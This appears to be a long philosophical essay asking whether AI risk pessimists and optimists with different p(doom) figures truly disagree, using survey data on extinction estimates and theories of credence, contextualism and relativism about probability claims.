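# Do AI risk pessimists and optimists with different p(doom) figures disagree?

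## What a pessimist and an optimist about AI might be disagreeing about

People who build, study or worry about artificial intelligence often state a p(doom), a personal probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. These figures vary widely. Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), put the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99 per cent. The same article quoted Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, who gave no number but called doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". On some philosophical accounts of disagreement, it is unclear whether a difference in probabilities is enough for two people to disagree, though most readers would say that Yampolskiy and LeCun do.

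Suppose a pessimist gives an AI catastrophe by 2100 a probability of 20%, and an optimist gives it 0.1%. Both are sincere, and both mean the same event. Do they disagree? If so, must one of them have made a mistake?

The pessimist and the optimist are invented, but people do state figures like theirs. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (quoted by Fox LA in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*). A month earlier Liam Robins put his figure at 17.42 per cent in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), up from 3.38 per cent about a year before. Survey estimates are lower. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a May and June 2026 survey in which a standing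 panel of AI experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10 per cent of the world's population within a five-year period. The median estimate was 10 per cent by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, and 2 per cent if it progresses slowly. For the years to 2030 alone, with slow progress, the median was 0.08 per cent, which is close to the optimist's number but covers a far shorter period.

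The gap between the two invented forecasters is realistic too. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together sceptical and concerned forecasters whose estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by about 20 percentage points.

### Credence and outright belief

A person who sincerely states a p(doom) is expressing a credence, which is a degree of confidence in a proposition. Credences are modelled as numbers from 0 to 1, where 1 is complete confidence that the proposition is true and 0 is complete confidence that it is false. Outright belief, unlike credence, does not come in degrees. To believe outright that it is raining is to take it to be true that it is raining.

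Outright belief and credence each have a standard example of disagreement. In *Disagreement, Credences, and Outright Belief*, Michele Palmira imagines Frank, who believes that it is raining in Barcelona, and Emily, who believes that it is not. Their beliefs contradict each other, so they clearly disagree. Palmira then imagines Marc, who has credence 0.6 that it is raining in Barcelona, and Lucy, who has credence 0.9. He calls this difference in credence a credal disagreement. The pessimist and the optimist resemble Marc and Lucy, so we need to explain why a difference in credence should count as disagreement at all.

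One way to look for a contradiction is to convert the credences into outright beliefs. The usual method is the Lockean Thesis, named by the philosopher Richard Foley, on which a person believes a proposition outright if and only if her credence in it reaches some threshold. The pessimist has credence 0.80 that there will be no catastrophe by 2100, and the optimist has credence 0.999. If the threshold is 0.95, the optimist believes outright that there will be no catastrophe, while the pessimist has no outright belief either way. If the threshold is 0.75, they agree, since both believe outright that there will be no catastrophe. At any threshold above one half, the pessimist does not believe outright that there will be a catastrophe.

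Some philosophers would still find a disagreement at the 0.95 threshold. Joel Yalland (2024), in *Us and Them*, a doctoral thesis on agreement and disagreement, quotes a definition by Bryan Frances and Jonathan Matheson on which two people disagree when one believes a proposition and the other suspends judgment about it. This definition would cover an optimist who believes there will be no catastrophe and a pessimist who has decided to stay neutral. But whether they disagree would then depend on where the threshold lies, and moving it from 0.95 to 0.75 changes nothing about AI or the two people. Other philosophers reject the Lockean Thesis and treat credence and outright belief as separate states. On their view, the two figures do not determine what either person believes outright, so the figures alone cannot make their beliefs contradictory.

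### The puzzle

Neither the pessimist nor the optimist says that a catastrophe will happen. If asked for a yes or no, both would presumably answer no. Both answers would be right if no catastrophe happens by 2100, and wrong if one does.

This raises a difficulty for a natural account of disagreement that the philosopher John MacFarlane calls the Simple View. As Yalland presents it, a person disagrees with someone's belief when she has beliefs whose contents are incompatible with it. By this test, Frank and Emily clearly disagree, but it isn't obvious that the pessimist and the optimist do, because neither has to believe anything the other denies.

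The obvious way to explain how they could disagree is to attribute further beliefs to them. Perhaps the pessimist believes that the probability of catastrophe is 0.20 and the optimist believes that it is 0.001. These beliefs can't both be true, because an event can't have two different probabilities in the same sense of "probability". On this reading, a p(doom) is an estimate of a quantity, like a surveyor's estimate of a hill's height, and at least one of the two estimates is wrong.

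The repair needs a quantity for the pessimist and the optimist to estimate, and people on every side of the AI debate have doubted that there is one or that anyone can estimate it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has called a p(doom) of 10 per cent "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", as Tim Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)*. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Amanda Shendruk (2026) calls a p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", because there is no agreed method for calculating it and because extinction by AI, unlike plane crashes, has no record of past cases to work from.

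These complaints are weaker than they may sound. Hinton's remark is about what people know, and a quantity can exist even if nobody knows how to estimate it. Shendruk's argument shows that a p(doom) is not a measurement, but it can still be a hunch, and a hunch with a percent sign on it roughly describes a credence. If she is right, the pessimist and the optimist have very different hunches, and we can still ask whether they disagree.

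The stronger claim is that no probability exists to estimate, however good the data or the method. If so, neither the pessimist nor the optimist can be right or wrong about it, because unlike the surveyors with their hill, they have nothing to measure. Neither has said that the catastrophe will happen, so it is unclear what, if anything, they disagree about.

Philosophers of language discuss a similar puzzle about matters of taste. If "ice cream is tasty" only expresses the speaker's enjoyment, then a person who says it and a person who denies it both seem to be describing themselves accurately, and their apparent disagreement disappears. Yalland calls this by its usual name, the problem of lost disagreement.

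### Whether it happens, and how probable it is

The puzzle is compelling largely because it conflates two facts. The outcome fact is whether an AI catastrophe occurs by 2100, and the probability fact is how probable such a catastrophe is, if it has a probability at all. Someone can think that "the probability of doom" refers to nothing and still think that the catastrophe either will or won't have happened by the end of 2100.

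Palmira's rain example suggests that people with different credences can disagree even if there is no fact about the probability for them to disagree about. Marc has credence 0.6 that it is raining in Barcelona right now, and Lucy has credence 0.9. It is already either raining there or not, and we don't have to suppose that there is also a fact about the probability of rain that they are trying to estimate. Yet Palmira finds it natural to say that they disagree, and most people would probably agree with him. The example doesn't explain why this counts as disagreement, and a critic could reject the intuition, but it does put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks disagreement requires a probability fact.

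Unlike a claim that it is raining now, a claim that there will be a catastrophe by 2100 is about the future. Some philosophers hold that claims about an open future are not yet true or false. Even they can accept that this one will be true or false once 2100 arrives, so the delay does not obviously support the view that pessimists and optimists don't disagree. It also doesn't matter whether anyone will be able to check. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's method for testing forecasts is to tie the prediction to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. As Harford points out, waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is the death of all humans. That is a serious problem for scoring forecasts, but it gives us no reason to think that human extinction would not be a fact just because no humans were left to record it.

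Expressivism about probability talk is the view that "doom is likely" expresses the speaker's credence and does not describe a probability fact. An expressivist still accepts that there is a fact about whether the catastrophe happens, and she can say that the pessimist and the optimist differ in how confident they are that it will. This makes AI risk different from a matter of taste. Two people who differ over the taste of ice cream may know everything about the ingredients and each other's tongues, and no later event will show that either was closer to the truth. With AI risk, the catastrophe will either happen or not, and one of the two credences will have been closer to the outcome.

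The expressivist still has to show that the pessimist and the optimist disagree. Saying that they have different degrees of confidence in the same outcome only restates the difference between them, and people can differ without disagreeing, as when one person has thought about AI for years and another never has. A theory of disagreement has to explain why a difference in credence counts as disagreement.

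### How large a difference

Palmira holds that credal disagreement comes in degrees. Two people with credences of 0.1 and 0.9 that Haruki Murakami will win the next Nobel Prize in Literature disagree more than Marc and Lucy do. If two people have credences of 0.25 and 0.26 about who will be the next president, he expects intuitions about whether they disagree to be shaky, and he thinks it is partly a matter of stipulation whether so small a gap counts as "real" disagreement.

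The pessimist's and the optimist's credences differ by 0.199, which is less than the 0.3 difference between Marc's and Lucy's. But their ratio is much larger, since the pessimist's credence is 200 times the optimist's, while Lucy's is only 1.5 times Marc's. It is not obvious whether the difference or the ratio better captures how much two people disagree, and the choice matters a great deal for rare and terrible events.

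Yalland would probably call the dispute between the pessimist and the optimist superficial. He discusses two people with credences of 0.8 and 1 that it will rain later, and says they disagree only superficially because both believe it will rain and differ only in how confident they are. Likewise, the pessimist and the optimist both believe there will be no catastrophe, with credences of 0.80 and 0.999. But calling their dispute superficial seems wrong, because it gives special importance to which side of one half a credence falls on, and one half is not an especially interesting number for a catastrophe. People ordinarily treat a house fire as a real danger even when it is less likely than not, and someone who thought the chance of one this year was one in five would act very differently from someone who thought it was one in a thousand. Torfinn Huvenes, whose work Yalland draws on, makes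 the more flexible suggestion that one could count only significant differences in credence as disagreements and let the context decide what is significant. When the survival of large numbers of people is at stake, the gap between 0.20 and 0.001 looks significant on almost any view.

### Disagreeing without arguing

"Disagreement" can mean an activity or a state. People disagree in the first sense when they argue, and in the second when their attitudes conflict in the right sort of way, even if they have never spoken. Yalland, who takes the distinction from Herman Cappelen and John Hawthorne, means the state, as do most philosophers who ask what disagreement is.

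Disagreement can be an activity or a state, and AI forecasting has plenty of both. Robins engaged in the activity when he debated Liron Shapira, a self-described doomer whose own figure is roughly 50 per cent. Two experts on different continents who fill in the same survey, one writing 0.20 and the other 0.001, are in a state of disagreement if their credences conflict, even if neither ever learns that the other exists.

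People can also argue without disagreeing. In one of Yalland's examples, two people both say that it is sunny outside, but one means that it is warm and the other that it is bright. They appear to agree but may only be talking past each other. Similarly, people can appear to disagree when they quarrel over a word that each uses differently, and "doom" is an obvious candidate. A heated argument about p(doom) is therefore poor evidence that the parties disagree. The fact that two survey respondents have never argued is also no evidence against a disagreement between them.

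A disagreement is faultless if neither party has made a mistake. Expressivism alone doesn't establish that pessimists and optimists disagree faultlessly. If there is no probability fact, then neither the person who says 0.20 nor the person who says 0.001 gets that fact wrong, but either could still have made another mistake, such as reasoning badly from the evidence.

Assessing a possible disagreement between a particular pessimist and optimist takes six checks, in this order. The first is whether both numbers are about the same event. The second is what a person who states a probability is saying. The third is whether one person could coherently hold both credences. The fourth is whether the two conflict in what they favour or oppose, rather than in what they think likely. The fifth is whether one of them must turn out less accurate than the other. The sixth is whether either is at fault,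 which comes last because what counts as a mistake depends on what kind of disagreement they have, if any.

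## Checking that both numbers are about the same event

Two different probabilities don't show that people disagree if they are probabilities of different events. Someone who puts the chance of rain in Barcelona at 0.6 and someone who puts the chance of rain in Madrid at 0.9 may agree about the chance of rain in both cities. Different p(doom) figures are easy to mistake for disagreement because people tend to quote the percentage without saying which event it refers to.

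### Different outcomes

Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent was for AI killing all humans. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that in the same week the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". These are three different outcomes. The Hindustan Times article also describes futures in which humans lose control but survive, for instance after gradually ceding decisions to machines or as the machines' pets.

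Some definitions of catastrophe are far milder. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated the probability of catastrophic outcomes from 24 AI risks between 2025 and 2030. Examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A financial loss of that size might not kill anyone, so an expert might give catastrophe a high probability and still think extinction very unlikely.

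When one outcome includes another, a coherent person must give the wider outcome at least as high a probability as the narrower one, and can give it a much higher one. Suppose someone has credence 0.001 that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and credence 0.199 that it will permanently disempower humanity without killing everyone. Her credence that one or the other will happen is 0.20. She could sincerely give the optimist's figure when asked about extinction and the pessimist's when asked about either outcome.

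### How wording moves the answer

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues, all run by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. In the 2016 survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers gave probabilities for five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5 per cent, and AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives the same median for the 2022 survey. Because the question gives extinction only as an example, respondents had to decide which other outcomes were as bad. The question also seems to presuppose that such machines will arrive.

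From 2022, AI Impacts also asked researchers more direct questions. In the general version, researchers estimated how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In another, they estimated how likely it was that human inability to control AI would cause the same outcome. A third version, added in 2023, set a limit of 100 years. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the wordings.

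| Survey | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | High-level machine intelligence has an "extremely bad" long-run effect | 5% |
| 2022 | The same | 5% |
| 2023 | AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| 2023 | AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 5% |
| 2023 | Inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% |
| 2024 | AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% |

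In 2023, the median probability given for extinction or disempowerment from losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances generally, although the first outcome is one form of the second and so can't be more probable. Individual researchers need not have been inconsistent, because different researchers answered different versions. Perhaps naming a mechanism made the outcome easier to imagine. Either way, if one person says 5 per cent and another says 10 per cent in answer to different wordings, the gap is poor evidence that they see the risk differently. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the share of researchers who gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction ranged from 38 to 51 per cent, depending on the question.

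AI Impacts collected the 2024 answers that December and published them in September 2026. Answers to the general question had a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18.3 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. The mean had been 16.2 per cent a year earlier, so it rose much less than the median.

Wording can't account for most of the spread among researchers, though. The 1,321 who answered the general question in 2023 all read the same sentence, and Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90 per cent of their answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. Some may have understood "disempowerment" differently, but it would be surprising if that explained such a wide range.

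Newspapers can leave out part of a carefully defined event. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that headlines about the 2023 survey gave a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The headlines left out disempowerment, which the survey had included, so anyone who compared that 5 per cent with Hubinger's figure would have been comparing different events.

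### Deadlines, conditions and dates

Hubinger's figure was for the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at about 50 per cent without naming a deadline, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Irving may be no more worried than Hubinger, even though his figure is about five times as high, because it may cover a longer period. If someone thinks there is a 10 per cent risk of extinction in every decade for as long as humanity survives, her probability that humanity survives the roughly 7.4 decades from September 2026 to the end of 2100 is 0.9 to the power 7.4, or about 0.46. Her p(doom) by 2100 is therefore about 0.54, slightly higher than Irving's figure.

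Hubinger probably doesn't think the risk is constant. In a follow-up post quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he called the risk from current models "low" and said he worries about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. If all the danger fell within the next ten years, a 10 per cent risk for the decade would also be the risk by 2100. Any later danger would raise the figure for 2100, so a ten-year figure of 10 per cent is compatible with any figure of 10 per cent or more for the century. We therefore can't tell from the two percentages whether Hubinger and Irving disagree.

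Other figures depend on a condition. *Will AI kill us all* also mentions Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly put the risk of extinction at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. To get an unconditional figure, we need to know how likely it is that nobody regulates or slows down, and how large the risk is if somebody does. Suppose a person accepts Williams's 0.7, thinks there is a 0.2 probability that nobody acts, and puts the risk at 0.05 if somebody does. Her unconditional credence is (0.2 × 0.7) + (0.8 × 0.05), which is 0.18. With the same beliefs, she could report 70 per cent or 18 per cent, depending on whether she assumes that nobody acts.

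*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* shows the size of this effect. The experts judged that 18 of the 24 risks had a more than 10 per cent probability of catastrophic outcomes under business as usual, but that only five did if people adopt pragmatic mitigations. A low unconditional figure may therefore come from someone who expects mitigation and would be alarmed without it. A commenter on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* concluded that low forecasts are a bad argument against regulation if the forecasters expected regulation.

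To find out whether two people disagree now, we need their current credences, but even forecasts of exactly the same event may date from different times. Robins's figure rose about fivefold in a year, so his old figure isn't evidence that he now disagrees with people whose figures match his new one. The 2024 survey has the same problem, since its answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. A researcher who answered 1 per cent in December 2024 may well have changed their estimate by September 2026.

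### Tracing a difference to its source

Suppose Priya and Daniel have settled all of this. On the same day, they each give an unconditional probability that the same catastrophe will happen by 2100. Priya says 0.20 and Daniel says 0.01. Their credences are very different, but we still don't know what they would argue about.

Most routes to an AI catastrophe require superhuman AI to arrive first, so each forecast can be split into two parts:

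P(catastrophe) = P(arrival) × P(catastrophe given arrival) + P(no arrival) × P(catastrophe given no arrival)

Suppose Priya and Daniel both treat the risk without superhuman AI as negligible, so the last term is zero. Priya has credence 0.8 that superhuman AI will arrive by 2100, and Daniel has credence 0.04. Both have credence 0.25 that a catastrophe will happen by 2100 if it arrives. Priya's headline figure is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20, and Daniel's is 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01.

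Priya and Daniel disagree only about how likely superhuman AI is to arrive. Priya would waste her time explaining to Daniel why it would be hard to control, because he already thinks it is as dangerous as she does. If it arrived tomorrow and they learned nothing else relevant, both would give catastrophe a probability of 0.25.

Ruth and Owen also say 0.20 and 0.01. Both have credence 0.8 that superhuman AI will arrive by 2100, but Ruth's credence in catastrophe if it does is 0.25, and Owen's is 0.0125. If it arrived tomorrow, their p(doom) figures would move further apart, to 0.25 and 0.0125. Ruth and Owen need to discuss whether people could control such a system, which is the only topic Priya and Daniel can skip.

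Arrival needs a definition as well. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, and the same chance that every occupation would be automated by 2098. Portfolio notes that the survey's authors are unsure why the two dates are 56 years apart. If Priya is thinking about tasks and Daniel about occupations, some of their difference over arrival may disappear once they notice. This is one reason Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' forecasters worked from jointly agreed definitions.

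### Accepting and rejecting the same proposition

Two people who have matched their outcomes, deadlines and conditions may not disagree even if one accepts a proposition that the other rejects. MacFarlane (2006), in *Relativism and Disagreement*, calls this the obvious test for disagreement but argues that it is wrong, or at least incomplete. He needs a better account of disagreement for his defence of relativism, but his counterexamples don't depend on relativism.

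Tensed propositions can be true at one time and false at another. You say at 2 p.m. that Joe is sitting, and I deny it at 3 p.m. If "Joe is sitting" expresses a single tensed proposition, I have rejected the same proposition you accepted. But we haven't disagreed, because you were talking about Joe's position at 2 p.m. and I was talking about his position at 3 p.m.

"AI will kill all humans within the next decade" works in the same way. Someone who denied it in 2016 and someone who asserts it in 2026 are talking about different decades, so both could be right. People can also disagree without one rejecting the exact proposition the other accepted. In another of MacFarlane's cases, Mary accepts at noon that Socrates is sitting, and at midnight Peter rejects the proposition that Socrates was sitting twelve hours ago. Likewise, someone who says in 2026 that doom will come within ten years disagrees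 with someone who says in 2027 that it won't come within nine.

Many philosophers think that propositions have their times built in, so that "Joe is sitting", said at 2 p.m., expresses the proposition that Joe is sitting at 2 p.m. on that day. MacFarlane offers them an example that doesn't involve time. Jane lives in the actual world and asserts that Mars has two moons. June, her counterpart in another possible world (another way things could have been), denies the same proposition. If Mars has three moons in June's world, her denial may be as correct as Jane's assertion. MacFarlane concludes that they don't disagree "in any real way", because each is talking about her own world.

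To repair the account, MacFarlane requires that the acceptance and the rejection *cannot* both be accurate, meaning right about the time and world in question. Requiring only that at least one is inaccurate would be too weak. Suppose that Mary accepts at noon that Socrates is sitting, Tom rejects it at midnight, and Socrates is in fact sitting at both times. Tom is wrong about midnight, but he doesn't disagree with Mary, who made a claim only about noon. MacFarlane finds counterexamples to his own requirement too, but keeps it as a working account because he has nothing better.

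Herman Cappelen and John Hawthorne think that Jane and June do disagree. According to *Interworld Disagreement* (Moruzzi and Volpe 2019), Cappelen and Hawthorne distrust the picture of two women in two worlds and instead describe what Jane would have said. Jane says that Mars has two moons, but if it hadn't had two, she would have denied it. She would then have rejected the same claim that she actually makes, and Cappelen and Hawthorne count that as a plain case of disagreement.

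Moruzzi and Volpe reply that "disagree" can mean two things. June disagrees with what Jane said, in the sense that she rejects the proposition Jane asserted. But she doesn't disagree with Jane's act of asserting it, because Jane was right to assert it of a world where Mars has two moons. Moruzzi and Volpe give the example of Andy, who believes "I am eating a sandwich", and David, who believes "I am not eating a sandwich". Even if we treat these as beliefs in complementary propositions, Andy and David don't disagree, because each is thinking about his own lunch. The second sense seems to me more useful for p(doom), where we want to know whether two people's states of mind conflict.

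Palmira also gives a version of the Mars case with credences. Jane has credence 0.4 that Mars has two moons, and June has credence 0.8 in the same proposition. He thinks they don't disagree either, for the same reason. If he is right, different credences in the same proposition aren't enough for credal disagreement. The credences must also concern the same world and, if the proposition is tensed, the same time. The pessimist and the optimist both live in the actual world, and "by 2100" means the same deadline for both, so their figures of 0.20 and 0.001 concern the same event.

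## Deciding what a stated probability says

The pessimist says, "There is a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100." The optimist replies, "No, the chance is 0.1%." They mean the same event, but it isn't clear what either is claiming about it. If each is describing their own evidence, both could be right, and the optimist's "no" would be out of place. If both are describing a single probability that belongs to the event, at least one of them is wrong. Philosophers have given at least four accounts of what such sentences mean, which differ on whether the two contradict each other.

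Much of the debate is about "might" and "likely" rather than percentages. MacFarlane (2008), in *Epistemic Modals Are Assessment-Sensitive*, classes "probably" with "might" and "could" as epistemic modals. Roughly, people use these words to say what some body of information supports or leaves open. An argument about "might" doesn't automatically apply to "20%", but both raise the question of whose information counts.

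### Contextualism and lost disagreement

Contextualism is the view that a probability claim is about how strongly a body of information, fixed by the context, supports something. In the simplest version, the information is the speaker's own. The pessimist's sentence then means that her information supports a catastrophe to degree 0.20, and the optimist's means that his supports it to degree 0.001. If they have read different things, both sentences can be true. The two speakers don't contradict each other, just as two people don't when one says "My name is John" and the other says "My name is not John" (MacFarlane's comparison).

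The view is attractive because people often call things likely while knowing that their information is partial and that others may know more. This would be reckless if they were claiming to know a probability that doesn't depend on anyone's information, but it makes sense if they are only saying what their own information supports.

But people also contradict each other's probability claims. In one of MacFarlane's examples, you say that the thieves are likely to be in Mexico by now. I say, "No, it's not likely at all", because I have just heard that someone saw them heading north towards Oregon. I can grant that Mexico was probable given what you knew and still reject your claim, and you would naturally take it back. If your claim was only about your own information at the time, I had no reason to reject it and you had no reason to withdraw it. This is the same problem of lost disagreement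 that arises with taste, except that here the claims depend on evidence.

Contextualists can reply that people in a conversation share one body of information. Keith DeRose gives a similar reply about knowledge claims, using David Lewis's comparison of a conversation to a game with a shared scoreboard. MacFarlane shows how this would work for "likely", which would mean likely given what the co-investigators know. This reading suits forecasters who work together, like those in the study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The pessimist and the optimist would then be talking about what the same information supports, and they couldn't both be right.

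Shared information could mean common knowledge or distributed knowledge. A group has common knowledge of something if every member knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. It has distributed knowledge of whatever follows from everything its members know between them. Suppose the pessimist's information supports 0.20 and the optimist's supports 0.001, but their combined information would support 0.03. If "the chance" depends on distributed knowledge, both of their figures are false. If it depends on common knowledge, anything that only one of them knows is excluded, and what remains might support 0.01, which would also make both figures false. So this reply restores the contradiction, but it may make each person's figure wrong even if it fits her own evidence perfectly.

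MacFarlane's main objection is that people can disagree without being in the same conversation. In his example, two research groups, unaware of each other, are investigating the cause of an epidemic. The first concludes that the disease probably spread to humans from birds. The second, with different evidence, concludes that birds are an unlikely source and that the disease probably came from spores in the soil. Anyone who read both reports would say that the groups disagree about how likely it is that birds were the source. MacFarlane expects the groups to accept this description if they meet, and not to protest that their conclusions are compatible. Yet they had no conversation and so no shared scoreboard. He thinks it is hopeless to stretch "conversation" to cover such cases, because a shared scoreboard only makes sense if conversations are fairly self-contained.

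Two experts who answer the same p(doom) survey on different continents are in the same position as the research groups. Robins is in a similar position, since he gave a much lower figure about a year earlier. He isn't in conversation with his past self, but it would be odd to call his two figures compatible on the grounds that each describes what he knew at the time.

Rudin (2021), in *Asserting Epistemic Modals*, defends even the simplest contextualism, on which a "might" claim is always about the speaker's own information. Rudin blames the problem on Robert Stalnaker's standard theory of assertion, on which asserting something is proposing to add it to what everyone in the conversation takes for granted. Suppose Andrea says that Paul might have been at last night's party, and Bertrand says, "No way, he was in Barbados." If Andrea proposed adding a fact about her own knowledge, Bertrand's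 "no way" should mean that she knows Paul wasn't there, which it clearly doesn't. Rudin suggests that Andrea is instead saying that her own information leaves open the possibility that Paul was there, and proposing that the shared information should leave it open too. Bertrand rejects the proposal because his information rules out that possibility.

On a similar account, the pessimist would be proposing that the shared information support 0.20, and the optimist would be refusing. This explains the optimist's "no" even if both have described their own information correctly. But a proposal needs someone to receive it, and the two epidemic groups made no proposals to each other, so an account of what people do when they talk doesn't obviously explain why the groups disagree.

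### Relativism and the assessor's information

Relativism is the view that the same probability claim can be true relative to one person's information and false relative to another's. On this view, when the pessimist says the chance of catastrophe is 20% and the optimist denies it, he rejects the same proposition she accepts, which is not the case on simple contextualism.

MacFarlane is a relativist, but he doesn't think this is enough. He applies the lesson of Joe's sitting to relativism too: two people can accept and reject the same proposition without disagreeing. If we judge the pessimist's claim by her information and the optimist's denial by his, both can be accurate, so the relativist also fails to account for their disagreement. That holds even if the optimist can truly say, "What you believe is false." Someone can truly say in the morning that the tensed proposition "it is night"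 is false without disagreeing with a person who accepted it eight hours earlier. MacFarlane calls this "faux disagreement" and would rather not use the name "relativism" for a view that provides nothing more.

In his solution, each assessor judges everyone's claims by the assessor's own information. Suppose a journalist listens to the pessimist and the optimist, and her information supports a probability of 0.05. The verdicts are as follows.

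| Assessor | Probability the assessor's information supports | "The chance is 20%" | "The chance is 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 0.20 | Accurate | Inaccurate |
| Optimist | 0.001 | Inaccurate | Accurate |
| Journalist | 0.05 | Inaccurate | Inaccurate |

No row can have two accurate claims, because one body of information can't support both 0.20 and 0.001. The pessimist and the optimist therefore meet MacFarlane's working condition for disagreement, which is that their two attitudes can't both be accurate, whoever assesses them. The epidemic groups also meet it, because it doesn't require them to share a conversation.

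It is harder to say whether this is a real conflict. If the pessimist and the optimist each aim to say something accurate relative to their own information, both have succeeded. MacFarlane admits that a speaker's aims won't explain why accuracy relative to somebody else matters. He instead follows Robert Brandom in holding that someone who asserts a claim commits herself to defending it against legitimate challenges, and to withdrawing it if she can't. The optimist may challenge the pessimist if he has good grounds for thinking her claim inaccurate relative to his information. She answers him by showing that it is accurate relative to hers. Both have followed the rules, but her answer doesn't satisfy him. They can go on like this until one of them changes position or, as MacFarlane puts it, "the game gets boring".

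MacFarlane suggests that such arguments serve to bring people's standpoints closer together. This is more convincing for probability than for apples or jokes, because people who make decisions together have good reason to want the same picture of the world and to learn what others know. If the pessimist and the optimist keep arguing, they will probably exchange evidence. This explains well why they should argue, but it is less clear that it shows they are in conflict beforehand, when each has judged her own information correctly and neither has heard of the other. A relativist can say that each would be entitled to challenge the other. A critic can reply that this entitlement comes from rules the relativist has built into the language, and that people who merely have different evidence have nothing to settle except what the evidence is.

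### How people judge conflicting claims

Both sides appeal to what speakers would find natural, which experiments can test. In an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Seth Yalcin, participants read about skilfully faked evidence that a mobster called Fat Tony was dead. One expert concluded that he was dead, and another that he might be. Participants, who knew that Fat Tony was alive, tended to call the first expert's claim false but the second's true. This seems to count against relativism, but a relativist can reply that people sometimes assess a "might" claim by the information its speaker had rather than by their own.

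Khoo and Phillips (2019), in *New Horizons for a Theory of Epistemic Modals*, therefore asked about pairs of claims. Their 240 participants, recruited online, read that police were investigating a rumour that Fat Tony had died at the docks. Inspector A found evidence there that suggested he had. Inspector B watched security footage that proved he hadn't. Each participant read one of six versions of what happened next.

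In one version, Inspector A says that Fat Tony "could have died at the docks" and Inspector B says that he "couldn't have". In another, the chief of police makes the "could have" claim in a television interview, and Inspector A calls it true while Inspector B calls it false. Two other versions replaced "could have died" with the claim that Fat Tony died there. The last two used the sentence "I have served on the police force for twenty years", in which "I" refers to whoever is speaking. Participants then rated their agreement with the statement that at least one of the inspectors' claims must be false, from 1 (complete disagreement) to 7 (complete agreement).

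Relativism predicts agreement when one inspector says "could have" and the other says "couldn't have", because no assessor's information can make both claims true. Contextualism allows either answer, depending on whose information the inspectors are talking about. Both theories predict agreement when the inspectors judge the chief's claim, because one inspector calls it true and the other calls it false. The averages below are from a later summary by Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell, in *Norm Conflicts and Epistemic Modals*.

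| Kind of claim | Inspectors make opposite claims | Inspectors judge the chief's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Fat Tony died at the docks | 6.03 | 5.89 |
| Fat Tony could have died at the docks | 4.13 | 4.65 |
| I have served for twenty years | 2.64 | 5.67 |

Participants mostly thought that one of the flat claims about Fat Tony had to be false. When the claims used "could have", the average rating was close to the midpoint of 4, even when the inspectors were judging the same claim by the chief. Khoo and Phillips conclude that the standard versions of both theories have a problem. A contextualist might say that each inspector took the chief's sentence to be about the inspector's own evidence. But then participants should have treated "I have served for twenty years" the same way and found the inspectors' verdicts on it compatible, which they didn't.

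Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell reanalysed the data and found that the score near 4 reflected a split among participants, rather than most of them being unsure. Some agreed that one claim must be false, and others disagreed. Khoo and Phillips's own theory, that "could have" can be about either the evidence a particular person has or the best available evidence, fits this split well. Readers who think Inspector A is reporting what the docks evidence leaves open see no conflict with Inspector B, but readers who think both inspectors are talking about the best available evidence do. It is worth asking anyone who states a p(doom) which evidence they mean, since "20% given what I have read" and "20% on the best evidence anyone has" are different claims.

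Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell then ran their own experiments. In the first, 540 participants judged whether claims such as "That person might be Fred" were true when someone made them, and whether they were still true two minutes later, after new information had ruled them out. Some participants changed their verdicts as relativists predict. But on average people showed no strong preference about whether a speaker should retract a "might" claim that later evidence rules out, and retraction is one of the main things relativism is supposed to explain.

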